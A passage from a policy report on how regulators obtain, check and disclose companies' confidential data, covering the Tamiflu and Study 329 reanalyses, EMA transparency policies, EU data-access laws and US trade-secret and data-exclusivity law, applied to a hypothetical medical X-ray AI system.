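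The case for secrecy is stronger for some entries than for others. A detailed account might reveal how the software interprets a scene, and the company could reasonably ask NHTSA to remove that passage. But a version number reveals very little, and without it evaluators can't compare one version of the software with the next. NHTSA could publish version numbers and redact only the sensitive sentences, which would still protect most of what companies care about.

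Even the full reports leave out the miles each fleet has driven, so 50 crashes at one company and 10 at another don't show which company is safer. NHTSA warns against comparing companies on the raw counts.

The agency also depends on companies to report truthfully. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted to submitting a false report. NHTSA could establish the omission because video of the crash existed, but there would be no such evidence if a company left a row out of a table of test results.

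### Models that banks and insurers buy

A bank that buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor may know little about how the model works, but the bank's supervisor can often learn more. US examiners can inspect the bank's records, including whatever the vendor supplied and any tests the bank ran. The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets federal agencies examine companies that perform services for banks. That power is clearer when the vendor runs the model for the bank than when the bank only licenses the software. It does not depend on the 2026 guidance on model risk, which sets no enforceable standards.

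The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. A firm's contract with a technology vendor that supports a critical or important function must let both the firm and its supervisor inspect and audit the vendor. A small bank would struggle to negotiate that clause on its own, but it can now tell the vendor that the law requires it.

American states regulate insurance, and about half of them have adopted a model bulletin that their national association issued in December 2023. The bulletin tells insurers to expect questions from regulators about AI systems bought from vendors, and advises them to seek contracts that allow audits and require vendors to cooperate with regulators. The insurer remains responsible for the decisions, so it can't refuse to answer a regulator on the grounds that the formula belongs to the vendor.

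In Florida, a state commission of experts has checked hurricane models against published standards since 1995. These models estimate how much storm damage an insurer should expect, so they affect what homeowners pay. The private firms that sell them guard them closely. The commission's review team, which includes a meteorologist, an engineer, a statistician, an actuary and a computer scientist, examines confidential material at the vendor's offices, and the commission discusses trade secrets in closed session. Insurers can use a hurricane model to justify their rates only if the commission has accepted it.

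This arrangement would suit many AI systems in these sectors. The vendor explains its model to one expert team instead of to every customer, and the sensitive files stay on the vendor's premises. Buyers learn which standards the model met. Florida has also paid for a public university model, so its insurance regulator can compare the vendors' figures with an independent estimate. Building a second X-ray system for comparison would be expensive, but a regulator could keep a secret set of test images and run every product on it.

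### Staff and skill

A regulator gains very little from receiving a million images if it has no one to analyse them. The EMA found shortages after only five procedures, in a field where regulators have employed statisticians for decades. Authorities that are new to AI will probably find the work harder, particularly in smaller countries, where one office may have to handle both recruitment software and credit scores.

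The EMA proposes simple standard charts for every application and deeper analysis only for selected ones, because participants saw the greatest value where an application was complex or its balance of benefit and risk was contentious. Psarelli also suggests deeper analysis when a company is not cooperating. The agencies plan to train assessors and are considering a shared library of analysis code. They found no evidence that the extra work had impaired assessments, but five procedures are too few to show whether it would with a hundred.

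The FDA faces a similar problem of volume with AI devices. It authorised 168 in 2024, and the median time from submission to decision was 162 days. It would need many more people to reanalyse every test set in that time, but not to rerun a standard calculation on a table of case-by-case results. The FDA, too, could reserve deeper checks for the products that need them, such as those that work without a doctor's review or whose results vary widely between hospitals.

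### Dependence on industry

Regulators often rely on money from the companies they oversee. The EMA gets most of its funding from fees, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the final compromise text of the new medicines law. The FDA also collects fees from drug and device companies. Critics worry that an agency funded this way will come to see the companies as customers.

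The compromise text describes the EMA as a public authority regardless of its source of income, and includes rules meant to limit personal conflicts of interest. In fields such as rare diseases, where most experts have worked with companies, people with competing interests may offer observations before the agency finishes an assessment but may not join the discussion or the decision. Staff who leave for industry must follow rules on lobbying their former colleagues, and the agency can forbid them from taking a new job. These rules apply to individuals and do not change the agency's reliance on fees. In the agencies' defence, companies owe the application fee whether or not the medicine is approved, and a company that wants to sell a new medicine across the EU usually cannot apply elsewhere.

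Developers can choose between notified bodies, so a body that asks for the training data and rechecks the labels may lose business to one that asks for less. National authorities appoint and monitor these bodies, which should discourage the worst behaviour. Authorities could test whether it does by occasionally repeating a notified body's checks on the same files.

### Conclusions that the public cannot check

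Confidential review can leave outsiders with almost nothing to examine. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* describes a Japanese product that searches a hospital's archive for similar past cases. The product had a standalone test on 30 cases, but its official leaflet reported only that it met the 70% success criterion. A buyer can't tell whether it scored 71% or 100%. The regulator may well have had good reasons to approve the product, but readers of the leaflet can't judge them.

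European medicines regulators say that they explain their decisions. Under the compromise text, the EMA must publish an understandable summary of its assessment, with commercially confidential information removed, and it also publishes redacted trial reports for some medicines. Secrecy makes data easier to obtain, because a developer will resist a request less if it knows that competitors will never see the files.

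Most of the public's questions, however, are about results that contain no trade secrets. A regulator that has recalculated the X-ray system's sensitivity for men, women, older patients and each type of scanner could publish those figures, with the number of cases behind each, while keeping the images and individual case records confidential. It could also state which files it examined and which claims it accepted on the developer's word. Hospitals would then know what the approval covers and what they still have to test themselves.

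## Opening the data to independent researchers

Regulators with the same confidential trial data can still give the public different advice, and outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. This happened with Tamiflu, Roche's influenza drug. The FDA approved it in 1999 but concluded that Roche had not shown that it reduced complications of influenza, and required the label to say so. The EMA and an advisory committee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the public that Tamiflu did reduce complications. Before the 2009 pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the drug.

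### Four and a half years to check Tamiflu

*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most of the favourable claims to a single 2003 paper, which pooled ten of Roche's own trials, most of them unpublished. In September 2009, a team from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, asked Roche for the data behind the paper. The team later wanted the clinical study reports, the documents a company prepares for regulators about each trial. A report can run to thousands of pages and includes the protocol, the analysis plan and detailed tables that a journal article leaves out.

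Roche gave a series of reasons for not sharing the full trial reports. It first said that another group was already doing a similar analysis. It then offered the reviewers a contract that would have kept both the data and the contract secret, and they declined to sign it. In December 2009 it publicly promised full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days", but sent only about 3,200 pages of extracts. Later it questioned the reviewers' independence, told them they had all the detail they needed, and said that checking medicines was the regulators' job.

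The reviewers also asked the EMA, which released tens of thousands of pages in 2011. But for at least 15 trials the agency did not have the full reports either, apparently because it had never asked Roche for them. Roche finally offered the reports on all 74 of its trials in April 2013 (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*).

A year later, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) published the completed review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*. They had obtained 107 study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, and their formal analysis included 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants. In adults, Tamiflu shortened the time until symptoms eased from 7 days to 6.3. It had no significant effect on hospital admissions, and it was unclear whether it prevented pneumonia because no trial had defined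 pneumonia. About one extra adult in 28 felt nauseous and one extra in 22 vomited. Taken as a precaution, the drug reduced the risk of symptomatic influenza by about three percentage points.

Doshi and colleagues found that serious adverse events had occurred in trials whose published papers did not report them. In *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency*, Wieseler, McGauran and colleagues (2012) describe a broader comparison by their organisation, a German institute that assesses treatments. Study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items the institute needed to judge a trial, compared with 46% for journal articles and 51% for trial register entries.

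The argument continued after the Cochrane review. According to a timeline by CEBM, the evidence-based medicine centre at Oxford, Roche published a 69-page rebuttal, the CDC went on recommending the drug, and England's chief medical officer rejected the findings. Critics pointed out that the trials had mostly enrolled healthy people with mild illness and were not designed to detect an effect on severe cases. That is a fair objection, since a trial too small to find a benefit doesn't show that there is none. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* adds that a later analysis, funded by Roche, found a benefit only in people with laboratory-confirmed influenza, whereas the Cochrane team had counted everyone who was treated. Because the Cochrane team published all 107 reports, its critics could check its work too.

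### What the patients' own records changed in Study 329

Study reports were enough to challenge the claims about Tamiflu, but in other cases researchers have needed individual patients' records. Study 329, whose sponsor is now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 adolescents with depression. The original 2001 paper concluded that the drug was safe and effective for them. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data.

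Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) obtained the data and reanalysed the trial. They found that neither paroxetine nor imipramine, an older antidepressant also tested, worked better than a placebo, and that both increased harms. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that average scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo. Chance could easily explain these differences (p = 0.20).

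The findings on harm depended on more detailed records. When a trial patient reports a problem, staff describe it on a case report form, and someone then assigns it a standard term for the summary tables. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the reanalysts had the original forms for 34% of the participants and judged that the company had given some events the wrong term, such as "mood lability" for what they considered suicidality. Recalculating the company's tables would not have revealed this, because the tables already contained the disputed terms. Without the remaining forms, the reanalysts could not recheck every case.

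For the X-ray system, the images are the equivalent of case report forms, because any mistake in the radiologists' labels carries over into a table of test results.

Correcting the public record took even longer than obtaining the data. The journal attached an expression of concern to the 2001 paper only after a critic sued to have it retracted (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025). A judge has since dismissed the suit (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

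### Regulators' hopes and worries

Five European regulators replied to the Tamiflu reviewers in *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?* (Eichler, Abadie and colleagues, 2012). They agreed that trial data should not count as commercially confidential once a regulator has finished its assessment. Patients join trials on the understanding that they are contributing to medical knowledge, and companies and regulators have no monopoly on analysing the results. The regulators also expected researchers to use the data for new purposes, such as predicting which patients would benefit from which treatment.

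The regulators had two main worries about publishing everything. One was privacy, particularly for patients with very rare diseases, whom someone might recognise even in anonymised data. The other was bad analysis, because academics have careers to advance and earlier positions to defend, and a researcher who analyses the same data many times may publish only the surprising result. The regulators feared this could cause health scares, with patients refusing vaccines or stopping their medicines.

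The statistics support the second worry. Suppose a researcher sorts the X-ray system's test results into 20 groups by scanner, age and hospital, and the system works equally well in all of them. If the researcher tests each group separately at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Eichler and colleagues suggested releasing data only to researchers who first submit a full analysis plan, much as an evaluator does when registering a test. They also asked whether independent researchers would accept inspections like those that companies undergo.

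Wieseler and colleagues replied that reviews based on journal articles carry the same risks, and that publishing protocols and declaring interests reduces them. They were more concerned about delay, and argued that regulators could release study reports quickly and should not wait for agreement on how to share patient-level data in a form that computers can analyse. Europe has more or less followed that order, since the EMA now publishes reports routinely but still has not published patient-level data.

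There has been little sign since then of the many hostile reanalyses that some feared. Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022), in *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, found 88 publications that had used data from the three main sharing platforms. Only three were reanalyses of a trial. One was the paper on Study 329, one suggested that the original analysis had overestimated a treatment's effect, and one agreed with the original analysis.

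### The EMA's two routes to trial reports

Before 2010 the EMA usually refused to release study reports. In 2007 it refused to give Wieseler's institute reports on an inhaled insulin because the manufacturer had not consented. The same year it refused a request from two Cochrane researchers for documents on anti-obesity drugs. The researchers received the documents in February 2011, after a complaint to the European ombudsman and more than three years of argument.

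The European Medicines Agency (EMA) changed its policy in November 2010 and began releasing such documents on request. Under a second policy, adopted in 2014, it publishes reports without waiting for a request. Companies have challenged its disclosures in court, but the EU's top court upheld the agency's approach, according to Citeline's *Big Win For EMA On Transparency*. The figures for 2025 come from EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026).

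| | On request | Routine publication |
|---|---|---|
| Started | November 2010 | First reports in October 2016 |
| What outsiders can get | Documents the agency holds, with confidential parts removed | Clinical overview and summary, study reports, protocol, blank case report form and statistical methods |
| Volume in 2025 | 207,730 pages | 2,439,274 pages, from 92 regulatory procedures |
| Main limitation | 421 requests waiting at the end of the year | Older medicines covered only if someone asks |

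The agency seldom refuses a request outright. Of the 475 requests it closed in 2025, it granted full or partial access to 309 and refused 14, ten of them to protect commercial interests. In most of the other cases, it did not hold the document, or the requester withdrew or did not clarify the request. The queue is a much bigger obstacle. At the 2025 rate, the agency would need more than ten months to clear the 421 requests it had not started, even if no new ones arrived.

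Drug companies made 46% of the year's 732 requests, academics 19% and journalists fewer than 2%. Researchers fought for the policy, but companies use it most, presumably to read about their competitors. An AI regulator that opened its files on request should expect companies to make the most requests too.

Routine publication avoids the queue but requires more preparation. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the company proposes redactions to protect patients' identities and, where it can justify them, commercial secrets. The agency reviews the proposal and publishes the documents after the company has revised them. Under the timetable in Quigley (2024), a presentation by the official in charge, the company has 30 days after the agency's scientific opinion to submit its proposal, and the agency publishes the documents within 120 days of the opinion.

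The EMA considers clinical data generally not commercially confidential and has rejected most of the commercial redactions companies proposed, according to Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA's Clinical Data Publication Policy*. The 2025 annexes do not include the number it accepted that year. A Janssen official quoted by Citeline advised companies that it was safest to leave sensitive information out of the reports. AI developers could likewise put less in their test reports once they know that outsiders will read them. A regulator can guard against this by specifying what a report must contain.

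The EMA also suspended routine publication at the end of 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam, and the COVID-19 pandemic prolonged the break. Except for COVID-19 products, publication resumed only for medicines with new active substances that received an opinion from September 2023 onwards. In 2025 the agency extended it to other new applications, including rejected and withdrawn ones, and to new uses of existing medicines. The policy still excludes copies such as generics and biosimilars. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* describes the year's output as in line with 2024. Quigley's plan was to publish older files only on request, so the reports on a medicine approved in 2020 may still be unpublished.

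### How a request for patient-level data works

Researchers who want patient-level data usually apply through a sharing platform. The best known are YODA, run from Yale University, Vivli, a non-profit organisation, and ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com (CSDR), which a group of drug companies and research funders set up. In 2019 they listed about 8,000 randomised trials between them. The details vary, but a typical request goes through these steps:

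1. The researcher finds the trial in the platform's catalogue and submits a proposal. It states the question, the data needed, the analysis plan, the plan for publication, the team's qualifications, its funding and any conflicts of interest.
2. The company checks whether its own policy allows it to share that trial.
3. A panel of outside experts judges the scientific merit of the proposal.
4. The researcher's institution signs a data use agreement. YODA's agreements limit the data to non-commercial research, and researchers are expected not to pass data on or try to identify patients.
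5. The researcher usually analyses the data in a secure analysis environment and takes out only the results.
6. The researcher publishes the findings, whatever they are.

Companies differ in how much control they keep. Bayer takes no part in the panel's decisions, according to the data statement in *Functional assessment in patients with castration-resistant prostate cancer treated with darolutamide*, a study of a Bayer drug. But on both Vivli and CSDR, the company that developed the data may refuse a request, as Law, Couturier and colleagues (2023) note in *Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency’s “Consultation on proposals for legislative changes*. A company that leaves the third step to others can therefore still decide the outcome at the second.

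Timing and cost vary too. For Janssen's trials, YODA may provide data only once the study is complete and regulators have finished their review, according to *Niraparib and abiraterone acetate plus prednisone for HRR-deficient metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer*. *Neoadjuvant–adjuvant pertuzumab in HER2-positive early breast cancer*, on a Roche trial, gives an expected wait of a few months on Vivli. Vivli's analysis environment is free for the first 365 days and then costs researchers a daily fee.

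### What researchers have been able to get

*A 10-year update to the principles for clinical trial data sharing* (Modi, Kichenadasse and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers could not request about half of the patient-level data behind newly registered medicines. For three widely used cancer drugs, nivolumab, pembrolizumab and pomalidomide, they could not request data from 90% of the trials summarised on the labels. Companies' reasons included ongoing patient follow-up, long embargoes, a requirement for approval in both Europe and the United States, and consent forms that did not mention sharing. Some of these reasons are temporary, but doctors are prescribing the drugs in the meantime.

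To test the system, Siebert and colleagues asked 40 sponsors for data from 62 studies, chosen at random from the 292 main studies behind medicines that the EU approved between 2017 and 2019. They received data for ten of them, after a median wait of 253 days.

One researcher then reanalysed each trial from the protocol and the data, without seeing the published results, and two others compared the outcome with the original. The team reproduced all 23 main results from the ten trials, although for five trials it first had to check its method against the company's analysis plan. The paper reports that only 16% of the trials were reproducible because it counts the 52 missing trials as failures. That figure reflects limited access and is not evidence that the other 84% were wrong.

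Ten successes out of ten are reassuring but leave a lot of room for doubt. If one trial in four had a flawed main result, a random sample of ten would contain no flawed trials about 6% of the time. The companies also chose whether to share their data, so the sample was not random, and they may have been more willing to share when they were confident of the result.

The most common reason for not sharing data, given for 13 of the 52 trials, was that an extension of the study was still running. Companies cited confidentiality for nine trials and privacy for one. Forty of the 52 trials belonged to companies with a data-sharing policy. Pfizer refused one request for lack of scientific merit, although a journal had already reviewed and accepted the protocol for the proposed study, and other companies shared data for it. The purpose of a request may matter. In a survey that Siebert and colleagues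 cite, 97% of trial investigators were willing to share data for a meta-analysis, which combines several trials, but only 73% for a reanalysis of their own trial.

Requests succeed much more often once a trial is listed on a platform. In a companion study, the same group sampled 62 trials from the catalogues of YODA, Vivli and CSDR and had already obtained agreement for 90% of them. The contrast suggests that getting a trial into the catalogue is harder than persuading a panel to share its data, although agreement does not guarantee a usable dataset.

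The university added to the companies' delays because its own lawyers took a long time to approve the agreements. After the data arrived, the researchers had to ask for missing material for five of the ten trials, and for one they waited two months for the list showing which patients had been randomised. In two diabetes trials, anonymisation had removed the patients' body weight, one of the outcomes the team had planned to check.

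Researchers have used the platforms less than the platforms' founders hoped. Law and colleagues report that CSDR received fewer requests than expected and that some researchers who were granted access never opened the data. Most of the successes are new studies that no company could have done alone. *Sex-based prognosis in industry-sponsored advanced solid tumor trials*, for example, combined cancer trials from nine companies. Its request to YODA dates from 2022, and the paper came out in 2026.

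### Four choices for an AI data-sharing scheme

A scheme for sector AI could start by giving researchers the developer's test reports and the table of case-by-case results. Researchers with reason to doubt the labels could apply to see a sample of the test images. Training images are worth the most to a rival, so they are poorly suited to sharing with many research groups.

A scheme must first settle who decides on requests for access. The developer has to be consulted on facts, such as whether a hospital's licence forbids sharing, but it should not judge whether a question is worth asking, since the most useful question may be the one it least wants asked. For medicines, Modi and colleagues recommend that companies confirm only whether a trial is eligible and that independent panels handle the rest of the review. The panel for an AI scheme would also need to screen out competitors and ask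 for a registered analysis plan. These two steps would meet most of the European regulators' concerns.

Test sets should be eligible for sharing with independent researchers by default. On the day its product goes on sale, the X-ray developer would list every test set behind its published claims, and give a reason and a reconsideration date for each one it withheld. Drug companies have cited unfinished follow-up as a reason to delay sharing data. AI developers could make a similar argument indefinitely, because they are always working on the next version. Any result that appears in a brochure should therefore count as complete enough to check.

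Deadlines matter more for software than for drugs. If the X-ray developer releases a new version every three months, a researcher who waits 253 days will receive data on a product that is nearly three versions old. Developers should have to provide usable data by the deadline, including an explanation of every column. Otherwise, they could meet it by sending an incomplete file. Universities could help by agreeing a standard contract in advance, so that their lawyers don't start afresh each time.

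Finally, both releasing the data and studying it need funding. The EMA paused its publication policy for almost five years when it was short of capacity, and Modi and colleagues report that the FDA leaves the release of study reports to companies because of the logistics. A scheme with its own budget would be less likely to stop when the regulator is busy. Researchers also need money, particularly for reanalysis, which takes months and often confirms what people already believed.

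### Two European laws that go further

The drug platforms are voluntary. Two EU laws create legal duties to share data with outsiders, and both handle some of these choices better.

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation on health records and other health data, includes rules on "secondary use", which means using the data for purposes other than treating the patient. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a regulator can obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

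| | European Health Data Space | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A national health data access body | The regulator in the country where the platform is established |
| What is eligible | Listed types of health data, including data from clinical trials and medical devices | Data needed to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to public health or elections |
| Deadlines | Three months to decide and three for the holder to supply the data, both extendable by three | 80 working days to decide |
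| Who pays | The applicant pays fees, which can cover the holder's costs | Researchers find their own funding |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, but access starts in March 2029 for most data and March 2031 for clinical trials | Open since 29 October 2025 |

Neither law gives the company the final decision. A platform that thinks a request would expose trade secrets has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend the request, and must propose another way of providing the data. Under the Health Data Space, a company identifies which data contain trade secrets, and the access body decides how to protect them. The access body can refuse the application if no safeguard would be enough.

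The Health Data Space would be particularly useful for testing medical AI, because its permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms. An evaluator could apply for X-rays from hospitals in several countries and analyse them in a secure environment, which would help with the shortage of cases at small hospitals. Users must publish their results within 18 months of finishing. But the regulation covers only health data, so an evaluator would still need the developer's permission to run the software. It is also unclear how much of the developer's own test data will be opened. The regulation covers data from formal clinical investigations of devices, but a test on stored images may not count as one.

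The Digital Services Act is useful here only as a model, since it does not cover X-ray systems or credit scores. Its record is still short, because the vetted route opened only a little over a year ago. Many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, so one national regulator has to handle a large share of the requests. If demand outgrows its staff, a backlog could form, as it did at the EMA.

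Companies that break the Act can be fined. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act covers that access under a separate, simpler procedure. Roche faced no comparable penalty when it failed to deliver the Tamiflu reports it had promised "within the coming days".

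## Protecting the developer's investment

Laws like these require the company that paid for the data to share them. Companies object that if competitors can see costly data for free, fewer companies will collect them, leaving evaluators with less to examine. Courts and legislators have dealt with this objection for decades, mostly in disputes over pesticides and medicines.

### The commercial objection at its strongest

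Suppose the X-ray developer spent $20 million on its million images and their labels, and expects to earn $30 million from the product before deducting that cost, for a profit of $10 million. If a rival obtains the images free and takes half the sales, the developer earns $15 million and loses $5 million overall. A developer that foresees this will not buy the images, so there will be no product for hospitals to use or evaluators to test.

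Real investments can be just as large. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court recounted a lower court's finding that Monsanto, an American chemicals company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data for its pesticides. Developing a pesticide could take 14 to 22 years, and the average company screened 20,000 chemicals for each one it marketed. A later competitor who could rely on the finished data would avoid paying for the failed chemicals as well as the tests.

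xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing by the company that makes the Grok chatbot, takes the argument further. AI developers look for good data that their competitors are not using, so a rival who merely learned the names of the sources could go and acquire the same data. The filing makes similar claims about the size of the data sets and the methods used to clean them. It adds that customers care how well a model performs, and that only competitors have the expertise to exploit technical details about its data.

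If the developer of the X-ray system published the names of its 40 hospitals, a rival could approach all of them the following week. An evaluator needs the names to confirm that a test site is new, but the public does not, so the developer can give the list to the evaluator in confidence.

The objection is strongest when training data reach a competitor, and much weaker when an evaluator compares patient lists on the developer's own computers, because a rival then gains nothing unless information leaks.

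### Copying, bargaining and embarrassment

Developers can lose money in three ways when outsiders see their data, and trade-secret law protects them against only two.

Disclosure can expose a developer to copying, as in the example above, and weaken its bargaining power. The X-ray developer may have paid one hospital $50,000 for its images and a second hospital $500,000 for a similar collection. If the first hospital finds out, it will ask for more when the licence is renewed, and a competitor that sees the contracts will know how much to offer. Prices and contract terms can be trade secrets if a company keeps them confidential and gains an advantage from doing so.

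The remaining loss is embarrassment from bad results. If hospitals learn that the system finds only 75% of nodules on images from portable scanners, some will stop buying it. In a footnote to the Monsanto decision, the Supreme Court said that a company can't claim the government has taken a trade secret when disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall. The company loses sales because the product has become less valuable to consumers, not because it has lost an edge over its competitors.

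A developer's embarrassment over a fault can look like a loss of bargaining power. A hospital that learns about the 75% figure may demand a discount, and the developer will say that disclosure has weakened its negotiating position. But the advantage it lost depended on the hospital not knowing about the fault.

Disclosing the training images would likely hurt the developer mostly by letting others copy them, and disclosing the hospital contracts would likely hurt it mostly by weakening its bargaining power. With internal test reports, the likely harm is often embarrassment.

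### When disclosure takes a company's property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto argued that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was doing this under a 1978 amendment to the pesticide law, which allowed the agency to disclose health and safety data to the public and to use one company's data to assess another's application.

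The Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that data can be property if state law recognises them as a trade secret. Whether the government had taken that property depended mainly on Monsanto's "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what the company could fairly have expected when it submitted the data. Those expectations depended on the submission date because the law had changed twice.

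| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Is later use or disclosure a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality and exclusive use for trade secrets | Yes, if it breaks the promise and the company receives too little compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Exclusive use for a limited time, with safety data open to the public | No |

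Monsanto lost its claim over the newest data because it knew the conditions when it applied. The Court held that a company that voluntarily submits data in exchange for permission to sell has not suffered a taking, as long as the conditions are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Monsanto could have kept its data secret by selling a pesticide only abroad.

Justice O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data. She thought companies had good reason to expect secrecy, because even before 1972 a general criminal law forbade officials to disclose trade secrets. She also distinguished publishing data from using them inside the agency, because internal use does not affect a company's position in foreign markets. Confidential evaluation likewise leaves the data unpublished, so it should harm a developer much less than publication would.

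The lower court had also found public disclosure useless because it thought EPA's approval and the product's label gave people all the assurance they needed. The Supreme Court left that judgment to Congress but noted that disclosure can be an effective check on EPA's decisions. The usual remedy for a taking is compensation, so a company normally cannot stop a lawful disclosure if it can sue for payment afterwards.

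Later decisions limit how far the ruling extends. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary sale of a harmless product as a special benefit that the government grants in return for property. The X-ray system is more like a pesticide than raisins in this respect, because it needs FDA authorisation. A tool for sorting job candidates is harder to classify, because a company can often sell one without a licence.

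Lawmakers are safest announcing the terms before developers hand over their data, because a promise of secrecy is expensive to withdraw later.

### How pesticide companies recover the cost of their data

Congress first required companies to pay for relying on each other's pesticide data in 1972, though that scheme left out trade secrets unless the original company consented. The 1978 amendment added a period of exclusive use and replaced EPA's power to set the price with binding arbitration. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* sets out the current rules, which work in stages:

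1. For ten years after EPA first registers a new active ingredient, the agency may not use the original company's data to support a competitor's application without that company's written permission.
2. After that, and until 15 years after the company submitted the data, a competitor may rely on them if it offers to pay.
3. If the two companies have not agreed on a price or a way of setting one within 90 days, either can start binding arbitration. They share the arbitrator's fee equally, and courts can review the award only for fraud or similar misconduct.
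4. Once both periods have ended, anyone can rely on the data free.

Suppose a company submits data in 2026 and EPA registers the pesticide in 2028. Competitors need the company's permission to use the data until 2038 and must offer to pay for it until 2041. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021) adds that a company can extend the exclusive period by one year for every three minor uses it registers, up to a total of three years. The extension rewards companies for testing uses that might not otherwise justify the expense.

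Both companies have reason to cooperate, because an original company that refuses to take part in negotiation or arbitration forfeits its payment, and a competitor that refuses loses its registration. EPA decides on the application without waiting for them to agree on a price, so a dispute over payment need not keep a product off the market.

Deciding what the data are worth is the hard part. A 1986 law article on compensation for pesticide data examined the only two arbitration decisions issued by then and found that both discussed the standard for setting compensation but neither resolved it. The choice of standard can greatly change the bill. If data cost $20 million and two companies split the cost equally, the newcomer pays $10 million. If they split it by market share and the newcomer has 10% of sales, it pays $2 million. If they base the price on the profit the newcomer makes by entering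 the market years earlier, it could pay more than either amount.

The law has separate rules for reading the data and for relying on them. Members of the public can request health and safety data, but EPA may not give them to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the original company's consent. Manufacturing processes stay confidential unless disclosure is necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. By contrast, the Justice Department (1984) pointed out in a brief for the Monsanto case that the safety data for a new food or colour additive were open to the public, and that competitors could sell copies without seeking approval.

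Compensated use could work well for AI test sets. If the X-ray developer spends $400,000 collecting and labelling a reliable test set, a regulator could use it to test three rival products and charge each rival $100,000 to reimburse the developer. All four companies would then have paid the same amount, and the regulator could compare their products on the same patients. But the developer knows the cases and may have tuned its system to them. The regulator would need fresh cases for that company, or an independent body would have to build the test set and split the cost among all four from the start.

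### Exclusivity periods for medicines

Drug companies get similar protection from data exclusivity. A generic manufacturer usually proves that its product is equivalent to the original and relies on the original company's trials for evidence that the drug works. Exclusivity makes the manufacturer wait before it can rely on those trials. It is separate from any patent, so it can protect a drug whose patent has expired or failed in court.

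| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical drug | Five years before a generic application, or four if the applicant challenges a patent | Eight years before a generic application, and two more before sale |
| New biological medicine | Four years before an application for a close copy, and 12 before its approval | The same as for chemical drugs |
| Important new use of an existing medicine | Three years, covering the new use | One extra year of protection from sale, if the company obtains the new use within the first eight years |

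The European protection periods will change for future medicines when the reformed law starts to apply, mostly from December 2028. The political agreement behind the reform kept the eight years of data protection but guaranteed only one further year in which competitors cannot sell copies. Companies can earn more time by meeting conditions, such as developing a medicine for an unmet need.

Exclusivity prevents a competitor from relying on the data to gain approval, but it doesn't prevent anyone from reading them. A regulator can therefore publish trial reports while the original company still has years of protection left. The main gap in this protection is that a competitor might submit the published reports in a country with weaker rules. The EMA's terms of use forbid this, but the agency would struggle to enforce them abroad.

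Medical devices get less protection. After the FDA approves a device in the highest-risk class, it cannot use that device's application data to approve another company's device for six years. Most AI devices instead reach the market through the substantial-equivalence route, where a newcomer owes the older product's developer nothing. Exclusivity for test data would be new to most developers of AI devices, and lawmakers could offer it in return for fuller disclosure.

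### European rulings on trial reports

Drug companies in Europe tried to establish that all trial reports were confidential. In 2013 AbbVie and InterMune won temporary orders that stopped the European Medicines Agency from releasing documents about their medicines, but the EU's Court of Justice set those orders aside later that year.

The decisive cases ended in January 2020. One concerned a trial report on Translarna, PTC Therapeutics' treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. Another drug company had requested the report, and the EMA proposed to release most of it after removing passages such as details of laboratory methods and dates that might identify patients. PTC wanted the whole report kept secret. The other case, brought by MSD Animal Health and Intervet, concerned toxicology studies of a flea treatment for dogs.

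The Court ruled for the EMA in both cases, rejecting an adviser's recommendation to presume such reports confidential. A company that objects to disclosure must identify the passages and explain how releasing each would cause it harm that is reasonably foreseeable and not just hypothetical. The Court found PTC's claim that a competitor might use the report as a guide to preparing its own application too general.

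Under a similar test, the X-ray developer could probably keep its labelling instructions confidential by explaining how a rival would use them. It would have much more trouble withholding an entire test report just because one page described those instructions.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

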